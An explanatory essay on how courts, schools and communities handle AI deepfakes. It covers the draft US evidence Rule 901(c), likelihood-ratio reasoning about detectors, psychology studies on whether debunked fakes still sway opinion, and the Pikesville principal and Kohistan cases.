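The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has been working on a compromise for the federal courts, draft Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Just calling it a deepfake isn't enough. If the party meets that requirement, the burden moves to the side offering the item as evidence, which must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not.

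The second step would change the present rule. Suppose that after the colleague testifies, the judge in the teacher's case thinks there is a 30% chance that the picture is genuine. Under the present rule, the judge would probably still admit it, because a reasonable juror could find it genuine. Under the draft, the judge would have to exclude it once the teacher had made her initial showing. According to the committee's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who claims to know what happened will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because the witness may sincerely believe a fake.

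If the judge starts 80% confident that the picture is genuine, the odds are 4 to 1, so the teacher's evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of at least 4 to get it excluded. A chatbot's "fake" verdict with a ratio of 3.7, like GPT-5-mini's in the test on images from X, would leave the judge 52% confident, and the judge would admit the picture. A convincing match with her staff portrait would easily be enough to exclude it. But if the judge is 80% confident in her wedding photograph and a detector with a ratio of 9 wrongly flags it as fake, the judge's confidence falls to 31%, and the judge would exclude a real photograph unless she could offer more evidence.

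In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges. Of the 905 who had never faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, 82% would require some initial showing before looking into one. Asked to describe that showing, 42% of those who answered wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a good reason for suspicion, and only 3% wanted an expert. One judge who had handled a challenge gave the example of a picture of a man in a place where he had never been. A dentist's record for the time of the supposed classroom scene might therefore get the teacher past this first step at little cost.

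The draft rule covers only generative AI, partly because Delfino warned the committee that a broader term could also cover harmless enhancement of security footage. The rule wouldn't apply if the colleague had pasted the bottle in with an ordinary photo editor, and the teacher may not know how he did it.

### Why the committee is waiting

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 that, at least for now, federal courts don't need the amendment. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Of the 931 judges who answered the survey, only 15 reported a challenge. The committee plans to keep the draft ready in case that changes.

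The survey may miss some cases. One judge pointed the researchers to a Texas informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The file in that person's case contained no ruling about the fake, and the details came out only at the informant's sentencing. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of no central place for courts to report fake evidence. She believes such evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

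The committee arranged to hear from technologists and lawyers in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a letter from a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes an October symposium on whether the draft is necessary and workable. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause difficulty for courts, though few cases had been reported. The committee doesn't appear to have announced a new decision since. Capra had calculated that a rule published for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so the teacher shouldn't expect it before 2029.

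### Should judges decide instead of juries?

Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, would go further than the committee. Her version of Rule 901(c) would have the judge decide, before trial, whether an image, video or recording is authentic. The judge would instruct the jurors to accept that finding, though they could still decide how much weight to give the evidence. Lawyers could no longer suggest to the jury that the evidence was a deepfake.

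Her reason is that jurors may believe a convincing fake, or become so suspicious that they reject real evidence. She compares this with disputes over whether a client's confession to a lawyer was confidential. Judges decide those disputes because jurors who had heard the confession would struggle to ignore it.

This would protect the teacher's wedding photograph from vague insinuations. It would also make a judge's mistake much more harmful. If the judge wrongly found the classroom picture authentic, the teacher's lawyer couldn't tell the jury that it was fake. Under the committee's draft, the jury could still reject a picture the judge had admitted. Delfino's rule also requires no initial showing, so even a party with an unchallenged family photograph might need a ruling on it. Delfino told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that the committee had dismissed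 her proposal "out of hand", and that judges would wait at least three to five years for new tools.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

In *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, Edward Cheng (2026) argues that courts don't need a new rule because people adjust how much they trust each kind of evidence. They trust banknotes because forgery is difficult and rare, and they trust testimony less because lying is easy. Photographs have had a high "base rate" of trust because good fakes used to take skill and time. Cheng expects that trust to fall as fakes become easier to make.

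This base rate is the starting probability in the likelihood ratio formula. A juror who starts with a 5% suspicion that a picture is fake should end at about 32% after hearing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. A juror who has learned how common fakes are, and starts at 30%, should end at 79% after hearing the same evidence. Under the same rules, the teacher would persuade only the second juror.

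Cheng finds a precedent in the history of photography. Courts once feared that photographs would overpower jurors, so they admitted a photograph only as an illustration of a witness's testimony, like a drawing, and the witness had to vouch for it. This rule was hard to apply to surveillance cameras, because often nobody had seen the event. Courts then began to admit such pictures on evidence that the recording process was reliable. Cheng thinks courts can go back to relying on the witness if fakes become both effortless and undetectable, or rely on the process if cameras that sign their photographs become common.

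*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hypothetical fakes that no expert can distinguish from genuine media. It argues that courts could handle them as they have always handled lies, by having each side probe the other's evidence and its context. A system that depends on detectors would fail against such fakes. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn has also argued that a higher standard for video evidence would do more harm than good.

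Capra replies to Cheng that jurors may take a long time to adjust, and that fakes will fool many of them in the meantime. A general loss of trust would also affect genuine photographs as much as fakes, so courts would still need a way to tell them apart. His strongest argument is that, under the present rule, a person's real evidence that a picture is fake may make no difference to whether the jury sees the picture.

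Cheng admits another problem with relying on trust. Members of groups that people already distrust more than others may struggle to make a court believe them. If pictures become less convincing, the teacher's case becomes her word against her colleague's. That is better for her than having to contradict a photograph, but only if the jury is willing to believe her.

### How Canada handles the same dispute

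Canada has a similarly low threshold. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what the party claims. The Canadian Judicial Council has issued guidance on applying existing law to synthetic media, but it creates no new rules. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council tells judges to weigh a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence, without dismissing it or accepting it just because the technology exists. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was manipulated.

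Canada's test resembles the first step of the American draft but lacks the higher standard that follows. A Canadian judge can still give a doubtful picture little weight. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

### Getting a detector's result into evidence

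The teacher may want to show the jury that a detector flagged the picture. In federal court, an expert who relies on the result must satisfy Rule 702. Her side has to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the opinion rests on enough facts or data;
- the expert used reliable methods;
- the expert applied them reliably to this picture.

Judges often ask whether others can test an expert's method, whether researchers have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. For a detector, the error rate is the hardest of these to establish. An expert who uses a detector to show that an image is fake should be able to point to tests on similar copies, repeat the result with the same version of the software, and explain whether compression or editing could have caused that result.

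She might instead try to submit a printout from an online detector without an expert. The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered this way, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The note suggests asking whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to the system, which could be a problem for detectors that keep their methods secret. In May, the committee held this draft back for further study too.

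A detector's printout might still be useful before trial, because most evidence rules don't bind judges when they decide for themselves whether evidence is admissible. If the draft Rule 901(c) were in force, a judge could consider the detector's result in deciding whether to exclude the picture, even if the jury would never see that result.

### Has any court admitted a C2PA record or a watermark?

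No court in any country seems to have published a ruling that admits or rejects a C2PA record or an invisible watermark result as proof that an image is fake, so a lawyer would probably find no precedent. None of the decisions in the committee's 2026 papers depended on either kind of evidence. A trial judge could have admitted such evidence without writing an opinion.

In American courts, Rule 901 lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify some machine-generated records in writing, and certify by hash that a copy is exact. Nobody then has to testify about those points unless the other side challenges them. An engineer at the AI company could perhaps certify the record attached to the colleague's picture. These rules may change. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*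 discusses a call by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to abolish Rule 901's provision about accurate processes.

Authenticating the record wouldn't prove everything in it. American courts generally don't treat a statement that software produced automatically as hearsay, so the note that AI generated the picture has a good chance of being admitted. A caption that the colleague typed is a human statement, and the hearsay rule could exclude it, depending on who offers it and why. The other side could also cite Golaszewski and colleagues on timestamps that can be replaced and validators that contradict each other.

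A watermark result may be harder to use. Google and OpenAI keep their decoders private, so an independent expert can't examine how they produced a result. A screenshot of a chatbot's reply would be especially weak evidence, because Gemini gave The Intercept three answers about one photograph. The best evidence would be a statement from the company that runs the detector, giving the detector's false-alarm rate and explaining what a positive result means. Companies don't have to provide one for a private dispute, so the teacher might need a subpoena.

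### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This lie becomes easier as more people learn about deepfakes. In the first trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested that video evidence might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from text or video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. These responses either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Other participants read an apology or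 were shown no response. The researchers then asked how much participants supported the politician.

Both kinds of false claim reduced opposition to the politician by roughly ten percentage points when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They had little or no effect when the scandal was shown on video.

That is encouraging for the woman in Iowa, whose evidence was a video. But the participants were judging politicians in a survey, whereas jurors hear both sides and see witnesses questioned. The experiments didn't test still photographs, and they predate today's video generators, so people may now be more likely to believe a false claim that a real video is fake. The result is less encouraging for the teacher, because people who trust what they saw over a false denial may also trust it over a true one.

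A bare denial is weak evidence because guilty people make it too. Its likelihood ratio is:

ratio = share of people who deny a fake / share of people who deny a genuine image

If everyone denies a fake picture of themselves, and 80% of people (an invented figure) also deny a genuine one that embarrasses them, a denial is 1.25 times as likely when the picture is fake as when it is genuine. A head teacher or juror who first put the chance of a fake at 50% should raise it only to 56% after hearing a denial. If lying became risky enough that only 20% of people denied genuine pictures, a denial would be five times as likely when the picture is fake, and the same juror should move to 83%. Penalties for false claims of fakery could therefore help people who tell the truth, provided that the penalties don't also frighten them into silence.

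American judges already have some ways to limit unfounded claims that evidence is fake. A federal appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Another federal court set aside a verdict for the defence after the defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured. But in *United States v. Martinez*, a court told a defendant who suspected that AI had altered some recordings that he could take his arguments to the jury. Capra thought this a poor result, because the first step of the draft rule would keep unsupported claims from jurors.

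### Who pays for the proof?

In American civil cases each side normally pays for its own lawyers and experts, even if it wins. Delfino worries that the cost of authenticating a genuine video could lead some people to leave it out of their case. The burden can also shift in practice without any change in the law. Yew wonders whether defendants will have to "prove the negative" by showing that they didn't do what a video shows.

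*DeMissie v. Ford* (2026) shows how unequal the two sides' access to experts can be. A man suing over a confrontation with casino security claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into the footage, and cited a 2.44-second jolt in the recording. The casino company submitted a forensic analyst's report and the police supplied a statement from their systems administrator, but the man had no expert. The judge also watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected his claim. Nothing suggests that the ruling was wrong, but a person who was right and couldn't afford an expert might have looked much the same to the court.

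A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, though judges rarely do, and in a civil case can decide how the parties split the bill. Defendants in federal criminal cases who can't afford an expert can ask the court to pay for one, but a teacher in a civil case has no such right. In England, the loser of a civil claim usually pays much of the winner's costs, but employment tribunals and family courts generally leave each side to pay its own.

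A cheaper option in American civil cases is for the teacher to formally ask the colleague, before trial, to admit that he made the picture with AI. If he refuses and she later proves it, the court must normally order him to pay her reasonable costs of proving it, including lawyers' fees, unless he had reasonable grounds to think he might win the point. She can also ask him to admit that her wedding photograph is genuine if he claims it is fake. In ordinary civil claims in England, a party who receives a document from the other side is treated as accepting that it is authentic unless they give notice in time that they want it proved.

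The timing of an expert's report matters too. In one New York case from the survey, a party claimed AI manipulation but submitted its supporting expert report too late, and the court never decided whether the claim was true.

Before she pays for an analysis of the picture, the teacher could ask to inspect the phone or computer it came from. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article the committee reprinted, considers this the only consistently reliable way to authenticate a disputed image. A real photograph is normally stored among others with matching dates, file names and system records, while a fake may have no related photos or records around it. Parties in a federal civil case can request such an inspection, though a judge may limit it to protect privacy or control costs. The school can make the same request about the phone that took the wedding photograph.

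## Does proof of fakery restore a person's standing with those around them?

Suppose the head accepts that AI software made the classroom picture, gives the teacher her job back, and writes to tell staff and parents. That ruling can't make her colleagues work beside her or make parents trust her with their children. Much depends on whether people stop using a picture against someone once they know it is fake, and psychologists have begun to test this with videos.

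### Do people disregard a video they know is fake?

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants in the United States watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to admit that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. In the third, participants in the UK watched an AI-generated video in which an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat.

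Before watching, some participants saw a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others saw a generic warning that deepfake videos exist, or no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated how likely it was that the person had done it and that the video was fake, and gave their reasons. The table shows how many judged the person guilty because of what was in the video.

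| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake video, generic warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake video, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Fake video with a warning (only those who believed it was fake) | 53.8% (28 of 52) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 50.0% (15 of 30) |
| Control video | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

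The warnings helped, but about half of those who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. In the first experiment, participants who saw the specific warning also rated Carter less suitable for a public position than the control group did, a judgement close to the one an employer makes.

Some of this may be more reasonable than it looks. The group who believed the video was fake seems to have included people who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who is 70% sure that a confession is fake still thinks there is a 30% chance that it is real. If they would otherwise have put the chance of guilt at 50%, and a real confession would settle the matter, they should now put it at:

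chance of guilt = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

If they are 99% sure the picture is fake, the answer falls to 50.5%, almost where they began. So if the head tells staff the picture is "probably" fake, the teacher may be worse off than if nobody had posted it, even among colleagues who reason correctly.

The experiments also used an invented person in an invented deepfake, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter or Palmer, while the teacher's colleagues may have known her for years. On the other hand, participants were warned before they saw the video, whereas the teacher's colleagues would see the picture first and might believe it for weeks.

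The generic warning made people less likely to judge Carter guilty, but no more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings of his guilt when the video was real. A school assembly about deepfakes in general might therefore somewhat reduce the influence of the classroom picture, but it could also reduce the influence of the teacher's genuine photograph of the wedding.

### Why an accusation outlives its correction

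Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Viewers who were warned that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" rated Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

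This surprised the researchers, because corrections often completely undo the effect of false information on people's general impression of someone. They suggest that the kind of claim made the difference. Earlier studies mostly used several loose descriptions of a person's behavior, whereas this accusation concerned one specific event. Once people reject the accusation, they no longer know who was driving. People find such gaps uncomfortable, and may keep using a discredited answer because they have no other.

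The teacher's colleagues face a gap of this kind, because if she wasn't drunk in class, they will wonder why a picture of it exists. Saying only that the picture is fake doesn't explain this. She would also need to say, for example, that someone took her portrait from the school website and used AI to add the bottle. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether warnings work better when they explain how someone detected the fake or what motive its maker might have had. Until someone runs that test, the advice to offer an explanation is based on the theory and on research about other kinds of misinformation.

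### Remembering, believing and disliking

Forgetting that a clip was fake doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about fifty short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or as a deepfake. Participants later read statements from the clips and had to recall whether each came from a real clip or a deepfake. They correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips. People who disliked Biden did better, perhaps because they had watched more critically. This is good evidence that people remember clear labels, at least for the length of an experiment, but the study didn't test how the clips affected anyone's opinion of Biden.

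Another study did look at American and Dutch viewers' opinions of politicians shown in deepfakes. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. A colleague could therefore remember and believe that the classroom picture is fake, and still feel a little less warmly towards the teacher.

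In the same study, the bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. If the same happened in a staff room, time might help the teacher more than further evidence would. But participants in an experiment can avoid the videos afterwards, while her colleagues may keep receiving the picture or hearing jokes about it.

### When the fake is sexual

The harm discussed so far is to reputation, which depends at least partly on what people believe. A fake nude can also damage a woman's reputation if people think she posed for it. But it humiliates her even when everyone knows it is fake, because people are looking at a sexual picture with her face on it.

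The public seems to judge pornographic deepfakes differently from other deepfakes. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) describe three studies of American attitudes, the main one with a representative sample of adults. Labelling a deepfake as fictional made people think it substantially less wrong, unless it was non-consensual pornography. In a follow-up, participants judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

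These studies measured how wrong people thought the act was, so they don't show whether people think less of the woman afterwards. Somebody can condemn the man who made a fake nude and still feel uncomfortable around his victim. The results do show that most people wouldn't excuse him because the image had an "AI" label. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, likewise argues that intimate fakes wrong the person shown even when viewers know they are fake, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that identifying such content as AI-generated doesn't necessarily prevent the harm.

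Sympathy for victims is uneven. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the UK and Australia computer-generated nude images as examples of sexual deepfake abuse, and varied the race and gender of the victim. Participants thought that men suffered less harm than women, and that Black women suffered less than white or Asian women. CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 1,700 people for a UK police science office, a quarter either found sexual deepfakes made without consent acceptable or were neutral about them. A victim who proves that an image is fake may still have colleagues who don't understand why she is upset.

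### What victims wanted

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes, eleven women and four men, in June 2024 for *There is nothing fake about the harm*. They also interviewed ten people who had made, shared or threatened to share such images. The sample is too small to show how common each experience is, but the accounts give a good idea of what proof could and couldn't have done for these victims.

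Participants in the study wanted people to believe them, but many expected disbelief. A woman the study calls Zara described the situation as "your word against theirs". Someone had put fake images of another woman, Taylor, on an OnlyFans page in her name, and one of her managers had followed it. When she told him the page was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle.

Having to prove that the images were fake came up mostly as a burden. Stella dreaded explaining to a male police officer that the body in the pictures wasn't hers, and couldn't see how the police would confirm it. The man who made the pictures had sent them to her first, insisted they showed her, and told her nobody else would know whether they did. A quick, private way to prove the pictures were fake would have weakened his threat. It would have helped less with her shame, because she already knew they were fake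 and still drank heavily and blamed herself.

Ashanti wanted to know that the image was "completely gone". Nobody could promise her that, because anyone who received it might have saved a copy. Removal procedures deal with the copies a platform can find, but the victims also worried about copies that might turn up years later. Ashanti imagined an employer finding the image during a background check for a corporate job, and wondered how she would begin to explain it. A dated letter from a previous employer or the police might then be more useful than a detector's report, because a recruiter could understand it at once.

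Speed also mattered, because Kim lived in a small town and her mother began to get messages about the images. But Kim also received threats against her workplace and threats to kill her mother, and she most needed the abuse to stop. Proof of fakery has no obvious effect on the person responsible. The perpetrators in the study knew their pictures were fake, and several described making them as a joke or a bit of fun.

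### Fakes at school

Young people seem to face this abuse at least as often as adults, but estimates vary widely. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, an American child protection organisation, in which 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States said someone had targeted them with a sexual deepfake. They also cite a study by Steel in which 36.3% of respondents aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent, and 33.2% said someone had shared such images. The surveys used different methods and age groups, so the gap doesn't show a rise over time. Surveys of adults have found rates of about 2% to 14%.

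These figures measure the number of victims, not how classmates reacted on learning that an image was fake. In many cases the classmates may have known from the start. If a boy runs a girl's school photograph through a nudification app and sends the result to his friends as a joke, the friends probably don't think she posed for it, so they would learn nothing new from an announcement that it is fake. The girl needs the school to stop them from sharing the picture and to make sure she can sit in class without anyone bringing it up.

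A school also has fewer ways to prove to people who believe the picture that it is fake. Staff can't show parents the fake beside the original photograph, because that would repeat the humiliation and because of the laws on sexual images of children. They will usually have to ask parents to take their word for it.

### The Pikesville recording

The case of a school principal in Maryland shows what happens when proof eventually arrives and is about as good as anyone could hope for. The fake was a sound recording, so there was no source photograph to compare it with, but the principal's position was close to the teacher's.

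On 17 January 2024, a clip began circulating in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish people. One version had almost two million views within hours. The police interviewed Eiswert that day. According to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), he told officers that he had never made the remarks, believed someone had used AI, and suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whose contract he had talked about not renewing.

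The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that when Eiswert's union representative told a local newspaper the clip was probably AI, readers took this as an excuse. Eiswert received threats, and the school system removed him from his post. Alfie Malone, a Black resident of Baltimore, tried to check the clip by comparing it with real recordings of Eiswert. They sounded the same, so he shared it. He told the BBC that the remarks also matched racism he had experienced.

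About three months later, the county's police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", and police charged Darien. A forensic specialist at the University of Colorado Denver had found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had added background noise afterwards to make the clip more convincing. But much of the evidence needed no expertise to understand. Police had linked Darien to an email account that sent the recording to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media. That account also held a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3". Investigators found that he had paid for an account on a voice-cloning website and uploaded a private conversation with Eiswert to it. They needed nine months to get into his phone.

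In April 2025 Darien, without admitting guilt, accepted that prosecutors could prove a charge of disturbing school operations, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

The proof changed some people's minds. DeRay McKesson, an activist who had called for Eiswert's dismissal to nearly a million followers, conceded that the clip had fooled him, according to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm*. Malone accepted it too, and felt sorry for Eiswert. But on the day he spoke to the BBC, he had met a friend who still didn't know that the clip was fake. A woman who lived opposite the school had known, but she was still angry and talked about the clip for several minutes as if it were real, until her husband reminded her that it wasn't.

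Eiswert now runs a different school. The judge who sentenced Darien said it was clear that Eiswert hadn't made the remarks, but expected that a "good section of the community" would always see him differently. The proof may have saved Eiswert's career, but he told reporters that the experience would never leave him.

### The Kohistan photographs

In November 2023, pictures of two young women with two young men from the same village spread on Facebook in Kolai-Palas, a remote and very conservative district in Pakistan's Kohistan region. Dawn's *Three suspects remanded over Kohistan girl’s murder* (2023) reports that someone had edited the pictures and set them to a folk song in a video to suggest that the couples were in romantic relationships. According to police, one of the women, who was 18, died on 24 November when her father shot her at home (RFE/RL's *Deaths Of Women Put Spotlight On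 'Honor' Killings In Pakistan*), but Digital Rights Monitor's *Kohistan young woman killed over ‘doctored’ images* (2023) dates the first posts to 22 November and the killing to 23 November.

Proof came faster than in Pikesville. On 27 November police announced that the pictures were doctored (Khan (2023), in *Police say viral pictures of Kohistan girl killed for honour were 'fake'*). By the next day Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency had confirmed it, according to Aaj News' *Photos that led to Kohistan woman's murder were fake, FIA confirms* (2023). Police also obtained the original pictures, the evidence the teacher would most like to have. All of this happened within about five days of the killing, too late to help the woman.

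Earlier proof might not have saved her either. Police first reported that a jirga, a council of local elders, had ordered the killing. Al Jazeera's *Pakistani girl killed after photos with boy’s arm around her go viral* (2023) reports that the district police chief denied this. Another officer later said that her family had ordered it. Whoever ordered it might not have trusted the police or a federal agency over the pictures, or waited for an answer. They may also have thought that the family's honour had suffered once the neighbours had seen the pictures, whether or not the pictures were real.

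The father of one of the young men evidently didn't expect the announcement to end the danger. After the arrests, he told Al Jazeera he had sent his 17-year-old son into hiding because he feared the woman's family would take revenge. The second woman survived because police took her away from the threats. A judge later let her go home with her father after she told the court she was in no immediate danger. Perhaps her family had accepted that the pictures were fake, but the arrests could also explain why she felt safer.

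In Maryland, the police took three months to provide proof to a large public, many of whom were willing to change their minds. In Kohistan, proof took less than a week, but the people who most needed to hear it had at most a day or two to act on it, and may not have cared. Where a picture could provoke violence, the person depicted needs protection before anyone examines the image.

### Proof for a staff room

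The teacher's colleagues are more like the residents of Pikesville. Most will listen, few will know what a C2PA validator is, and some will hear only a second-hand account of the evidence she shows the head teacher. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a signed provenance record or a watermark result persuades colleagues, parents or relatives, so she shouldn't assume that either would.

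A picture may work better than a certificate. When participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments explained why they thought a video was fake, more of them mentioned something they had noticed in it, such as a visual defect, than mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 people who had seen the warning and thought the video was fake referred to the video, and six referred to the warning. People seem to prefer a conclusion they can check with their own eyes. With the staff portrait beside the classroom picture, they can see the same collar and the same strands of hair in both. The portrait also shows them how somebody made the fake, which a bare denial leaves unexplained.

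Showing people the comparison means showing them the fake again. That is probably worth it for the classroom picture, since most of them have already seen it. For a fake nude, it would add to the harm, so it would be better for one person to look at the evidence in private and vouch for the result.

That person should be someone whom the audience trusts and who has no obvious reason to take her side. Eiswert's union representative was right about the recording on the first day, but his job was to defend Eiswert, and readers discounted what he said. A head teacher who had suspended her and then changed his mind would be more convincing. The parents who first shared the picture might be too, if they posted a correction in the same group, where it would reach many of the people who had believed them.

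A technical result is most useful here. The head can read the validator's report, ask an expert if he needs to, and then tell everyone else his conclusion in plain words. If the evidence is strong enough, he should write that the picture is fake, without adding "probably".

His choice of words may matter in another way. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, describes earlier research by Epstein and colleagues in which people took "AI generated" to describe how content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that it was meant to mislead. A letter calling the picture "AI-generated" could leave parents wondering whether it was a harmless joke or an illustration of something that really happened. It would be clearer to write that somebody used AI to make a false picture of a member of staff, that she was not drunk in class, and that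 anyone who still has the picture should delete it.

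## Who should bear the burden, and what tools would that require?

By the time the head writes that letter, the teacher may have searched for the source photograph, tried several watermark checkers and paid an expert. Much of this work fell to her because she was the one who complained. Some of it could instead fall to the colleague who uploaded the picture, the platform that displayed it, the company whose software made it, or the state.

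| Party | Evidence it holds | Cost of producing it | What a wrong decision costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person depicted | Whether she consented, where she was, perhaps the source photograph | Low for a statement, high for proof of fakery | Her job, her safety, her relationships |
| Uploader | Where the file came from, any permission | Low if they took the picture, high if they only passed it on | Lost speech, sometimes an exposed source |
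| Platform | The file as uploaded, the time, the account | Low once it has built the system | Little, unless a regulator fines it |
| AI company | The watermark decoder, perhaps the prompt and the account | Low if it kept records | Little, unless a regulator fines it |
| State | The power to make others disclose evidence | High, and slow | Public money and trust |

The teacher can easily say that she didn't consent, but she would struggle to prove how someone made the picture. The colleague knows how, but has a strong reason to lie. The platform and the AI company can often check at little expense, but they lose little if they don't, so placing a burden on them would give them a reason to check. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument about accidents, that the cost should fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply.

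An AI company can also block requests for abusive images, so that there is no fake to disprove. CIR collected 1,625 requests asking Grok for such images, and more than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone. CIR argues that X could have blocked these phrases without much effect on other users. But CIR found the requests partly by searching for keywords, so the wording of abusive requests in general may vary more.

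In his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, Gregory (2023) reported hearing from people around the world that responsibility shouldn't rest mainly on those who view an image. He added that the average person can't be expected to keep up with watermarking or run several tools on one picture. It is even less reasonable to expect this of someone who has just found a fake nude of herself.

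### When is it worth demanding proof?

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests to remove intimate images, of which 950 are truthful and 50 are false. If it removes everything, it wrongly removes 50 images. If it demands proof that the image is fake, and 60% of the truthful people can't provide any, it turns away 570 of them in order to stop the 50 false requests. (These figures are invented, and assume that nobody can fabricate the proof.) The demand does more good than harm only if:

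harm of one wrongful removal / harm of leaving one abusive image up > truthful people refused / false requests stopped

The right-hand side is 570 / 50, so wrongly removing an image would have to be more than 11 times as harmful as leaving an abusive one online. That is hard to believe, especially because the platform can restore an image it removed by mistake.

The answer changes if the requests come from politicians who dislike a picture and half of them are lying. Demanding proof then turns away 300 truthful people and stops 500 false requests, so it does less harm overall if wrongly removing a genuine picture is more than 0.6 times as harmful as leaving a fake one up. Just before an election, a wrongful removal could easily be that harmful. A low burden of proof for intimate images therefore doesn't justify a low burden everywhere.

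Better tools could also lead platforms to demand more proof. If 90% of truthful victims of intimate image abuse could prove their case, the ratio in the first example would drop from 11.4 to 1.9. A platform might then require proof from everyone, and the 95 people who still had no proof would be worse off than if the tools had not improved.

### The case against moving the burden

Someone who uploads a genuine photograph may be no more able to prove it is real than the teacher is to prove that a fake is fake. The photograph may be old or have come from a friend, and most photographs have no credential. If the rule is that platforms remove any picture not proved real, they will remove genuine photographs whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Critics already worry that the Take It Down Act leads platforms to remove too much, and this rule would add to the problem.

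Satire usually depends on using someone's likeness without permission. A minister won't consent to a video that mocks her, so a strict consent rule would ban it. Gregory describes AI satire as "a critical and protected form of free speech". An exception for satire would protect it, but someone would then have to judge what each picture means, which no provenance tool can do.

News reporting raises a similar problem. A newspaper exposing an altered picture, such as the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, may need to print it. Software that searches for her face, or for a fingerprint of the picture, would flag the newspaper's copy as well as the White House's.

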